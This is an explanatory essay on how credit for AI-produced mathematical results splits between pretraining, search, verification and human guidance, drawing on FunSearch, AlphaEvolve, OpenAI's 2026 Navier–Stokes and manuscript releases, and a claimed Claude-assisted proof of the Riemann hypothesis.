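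A blind search doesn't have to be random. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) recounts Campbell's example of a single-celled paramecium that meets an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it can move. It could try the directions in a fixed order and its search would still be blind, because it doesn't know in advance which direction is clear.

A language model's attempts are only partly blind, because pretraining makes good answers much more likely than chance would. Gabora (2014), in *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, argues that variation and selection is a useful explanation only where nothing favours good variants from the start. Campbell's answer to such objections was that any guidance comes from earlier rounds of variation and selection, so only the step beyond existing knowledge has to be blind.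 For a language model, however, people did much of that earlier selection when they decided what to write and publish. Campbell's answer therefore supports the idea of a selection process, but weakens the claim that the system deserves all the credit.

Developers can also vary how much they tell a model about a research task. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) finds that detailed information leads models towards familiar ideas, and that withholding some of it makes creative proposals more likely. The paper's method then uses results from earlier proposals to choose which new ones to put through resource-intensive tests.

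### Dividing the credit between model and verifier

In a simple case, one can calculate how much the pretrained model and the verifier each contribute to finding an answer. In the addition example at the start, the model got 5% of its sums right. A blind guess among the 900 three-digit numbers has a 1 in 900 chance of being right, so identifying the answer takes log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits of information. The model's existing knowledge supplies log₂(0.05 × 900), or 5.5 bits, and selection supplies the remaining log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Selection supplies more of the information when correct answers are rarer before training.

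This measures only the search for an answer, not the reasons to believe it, which depend more on the verifier. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes new expression from new knowledge that we have good reason to accept. According to the paper, improvement has to come from a test that doesn't merely reproduce the model's own distribution. A proof checker provides such a test, but it doesn't generate proofs, and a model that wrote random symbols would almost never give it a valid one.

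An experiment can estimate how much of a gain comes from selection by removing selection and keeping the rest of the training. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiment, selection accounted for about three quarters of the gain on Blocksworld. On MATH-500, by contrast, random rewards alone produced about three quarters of the gain that Shao and colleagues got from rewarding correct answers. Campbell's account fits the Blocksworld result much better than the MATH-500 result, although both experiments involve reinforcement learning or something close to it.

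A result built from existing parts can be new even if it didn't come from blind variation. If a model proved an open conjecture using existing lemmas and a carefully directed search, mathematicians would know something they hadn't known before. Whether the variation was blind would still matter for deciding who deserves the credit.

### What "only recombination" would have to mean

In the broadest sense, models and people both only recombine existing material. A proof uses existing symbols, definitions and techniques, and an English sentence uses existing words, whoever writes it. Sceptics often say that a model only recombines its training data, but in this broad sense the claim doesn't distinguish models from people.

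To test the claim that an output only recombines existing parts, researchers have to specify the parts and the permitted ways of joining them before anyone sees the output. For a proof, the parts might be all the lemmas published before a certain date, and the permitted step might be to apply one lemma to the result of another. A proof that needed an unpublished lemma would then count against the claim, unless that lemma followed from the published ones in a few such steps. Researchers must also limit the number of steps, because a long enough chain of simple steps can produce any formal proof.

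Researchers would then have to apply the same definition to human work. If celebrated human proofs also counted as recombination, the definition wouldn't show a difference between people and models. If they didn't, researchers would still have to find out whether the difference lay in the ideas or only in the length of the search.

A more ambitious test would train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it could make that discovery. Success would rule out recall, as long as no later text had leaked into the training data. It would also show what the model could build from the knowledge available at the time, and researchers could compare its work with the original human discovery. The prompt would need as much care as the data, because a precise question can give away part of the answer. For example, asking a model what geometry looks like without the parallel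 axiom tells it which rule to drop.

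## What AI results on open problems show

A correct solution to a problem can't be a copy of a published one if the problem really was open. The ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 was said to have solved in 2025 had already been solved. Even when a problem is open, the ideas in a solution may come from earlier work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that the company says settle or make substantial progress on long-standing problems. Specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

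An original solution can come from training, search or human guidance, so it doesn't show that training gave the model a new ability. Training determines how likely the model is to write each possible answer. Search is the work the model does on the problem when it is used, such as making many attempts, running code or passing results between copies of itself. Human guidance includes choosing the problem, suggesting an approach and deciding which partial results to pursue.

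### Selection while the model stays fixed

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, found new mathematics using a language model whose parameters never changed. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are made of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, and a cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the size of the largest cap set is unknown.

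The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. FunSearch then looked for a better way to set the priorities:

1. It takes two high-scoring priority functions from a database and puts them in the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
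4. If the function works, its code and score go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

With runs of around a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

FunSearch selects programs but doesn't train the model on them. It puts the selected programs into later prompts, so small improvements can add up, as they do in staged training, to a function that the model would almost never write from scratch. But the improvements are stored only in the database, so FunSearch's model, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, was no better after the search than before.

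AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor, applies the same idea to whole programs and uses newer Gemini models. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that needs 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice to 4×4 matrices, first to blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

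DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Results got worse when the models always started from the same program instead of from earlier successes, so selection improved results beyond what repeated sampling alone achieved. Results also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a smaller model, so the search depended on what the model had learned in training. People also had to choose each problem and write a program to score the answers.

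### A fixed budget for 68 open problems

If a model can produce new results through search, without further training, a fair comparison must give each model the same amount of search. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test (September 2026) sets a fixed budget for each of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of them, and three other models solved none.

There were too few successes to rank the models. At 95% confidence, two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, and no successes with a rate of up to about 4%. If a coin flip had decided whether Astra or one particular rival solved each of the two problems, Astra would have solved both a quarter of the time. The test shows that a publicly announced model can sometimes solve an open problem within a set budget. It can't show why, because models from different developers differ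 in their pretraining as well as in any later rounds of selection.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI used far more computation on one of the most famous open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest if a smooth outside force acts on it. The prize rules accept this version, although it leaves open whether a singularity can form without an outside force.

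The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, and combine them into a solution with a singularity. But the combined force may not be smooth. Similarly, the waves sin(2x)/2, sin(4x)/4, sin(8x)/8 and so on are all smooth, but their infinite sum is so jagged that it has no well-defined slope anywhere. If the waves shrink much faster, the sum is smooth. For a fluid, the combined force has to stay smooth while the speed grows without limit.

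By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a singularity forms in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, when the force acting on the fluid is rough. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work and that the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

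All three sources of success played a part in the project, according to OpenAI's own account. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others looked for a singularity.

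Nearly 100 of these agents soon solved an easier problem by showing that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

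The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens before reaching the result. That is as much text as 8 million maximum-length answers in Yue and colleagues' tests, which made at most 1,024 attempts per problem. The agents could also build on one another's partial results, which independent attempts can't do. OpenAI says the staff's follow-up prompts drew on ideas the agents had already produced, so people seem to have selected ideas more than they invented them during the run. But the strategy had been published before the run began.

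GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, which accepted it. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, so people still have to do that. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to learn anything from it. In October the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed analysis and verification, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

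### Disputes over where the ideas came from

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working together privately on the same strategy, with help from several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to Quanta Magazine, they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

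Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex throughout. Live Science reports that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He has said he doesn't know whether it did. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denies the allegations about the proof's origins. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

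The dates allow for this possibility but don't show that it happened. Training of the internal model began six days after Lean verified the pair's Euler proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge didn't have a finished solution to the prize problem, so their drafts can't have contained one, but they could have contained methods for keeping the force smooth, the step missing from the published work. OpenAI replies that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result needs no force while the pair's does. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different.

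If the drafts did enter the training data, the final proof would still be new, but some of the model's ability would have come from recent human work instead of from selection among its own outputs. An independent auditor could search the training data for the drafts. Finding them would show that the model had trained on them, but not how much they helped. A search that found nothing would be weaker evidence that the model hadn't learned from the drafts, because the data could contain the same ideas in other words.

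The rumour also guided OpenAI, which began its attempt because of it. A report that someone has solved a problem suggests that the problem is worth attempting. Martin Hairer told NPR that mathematicians had already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the prize problems to be solved.

A similar dispute arose in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of the information behind the discovery came from the group. To find out what Claude added, one would have to compare its conclusions with what the group had told it.

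### 722 manuscripts, mostly from single prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

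If this account is right, the manuscripts are better evidence of the model's own ability than the Navier–Stokes proof, because the model produced them without a swarm of agents or repeated advice from staff. Outsiders can't confirm the account yet. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

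OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published about one family of results for every 11 problems, but this isn't a success rate, since a family may not correspond to exactly one problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are very specific or run against what experts believed. A system that chooses its own questions could favour those it can answer, which would make its results look more impressive than solving the same number of problems chosen beforehand by people.

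The checking is far from complete. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument on which two other papers depended, and revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but says some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted says its involvement doesn't validate the results.

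These results are too varied to trace to one method or source of ideas. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but not the prompts, so for most results outsiders can't tell whether the question already included a hint of the decisive idea.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Its important zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all of those real parts equal 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims only that none is greater than 7/8. This would limit how far the number of primes up to x can stray from its standard estimate. Apart from smaller factors, the error would be at most about x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10^16, the two limits are 10^14 and 10^8.

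Terence Tao called this result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the result is one of the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure and that people edited the manuscript to make it readable. We therefore can't assume that the claim of one prompt and three hours of thinking applies to this result, where it would matter most.

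### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers a generalised version for functions that describe the primes in sequences with a fixed step, such as 3, 7, 11 and 15. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. A draft in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and he considered it unreadable.

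The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. In simplified form, the method proves a limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points.

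Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's note describes a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Accounts differ on who thought of this substitute. Maier takes the note to mean that Claude thought of the chain. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument and may have made mistakes in describing the parts Claude worked out, so his note is uncertain evidence of who contributed what.

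Claude had been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026 and failed. According to Anthropic, it produced a smaller result about the zeta function instead. The later success could reflect a better model, several weeks of further work or Alpöge's direction. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his announcement didn't say which version of Claude he had used.

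Specialists checked the Lean code unusually quickly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct. Maier reports that four checkers written independently of Lean's own had accepted the proof, and that people had compared the formal statement with the classical one. Some of the longest checks were still running on the morning of 22 November, but none had rejected the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the verification and found no errors.

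The Clay Institute has not recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. Acceptance may depend on making the proof understandable, since nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain all of it. Until someone can, it will also be hard to tell whether the proof contains a fundamentally new idea or combines a very large number of known ones.

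### Why nobody can yet divide the credit

Training and search can strengthen each other, so there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of solving a problem per attempt, and training raises this to 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one success is then:

| Model | 10 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001% | 1% |
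| After training | 1% | Over 99.9% |

More training or more search alone raises the chance of success to only about 1%, but together they make success almost certain. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from training if the comparison starts with the untrained model and more search, but from search if it starts with the trained model and ten attempts. Human guidance complicates the calculation in the same way, because a hint that made the right approach a thousand times as likely would have the same effect as the training.

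Measuring these effects would require at least results for each combination, and no developer has published a comparison that isolates what repeated training contributed to any of these discoveries. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but The Rundown AI points out that no controlled comparison shows how large the difference is. OpenAI also said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This total doesn't show how many of the problems the model could have solved when the month began, or whether the training was mainly selection, new data or something else.

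OpenAI could learn much more by testing saved versions of the model from before and after a period of training. It would have to give both versions the same problems, prompts, tools and budget, and report every failure. It could start with 50 problems that the trained model had solved in a single run, and give the earlier version 1,000 attempts at each. At three hours per attempt, that would take the equivalent of 150,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the earlier version failed all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem would probably be below 0.3%. OpenAI would also need to retest the trained version, because some of its original successes may have been lucky.

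Even a large difference would reflect everything that changed during training. To isolate selection, OpenAI would have to train a third version with the same new data and amount of computation, but without favouring the outputs that passed a check.
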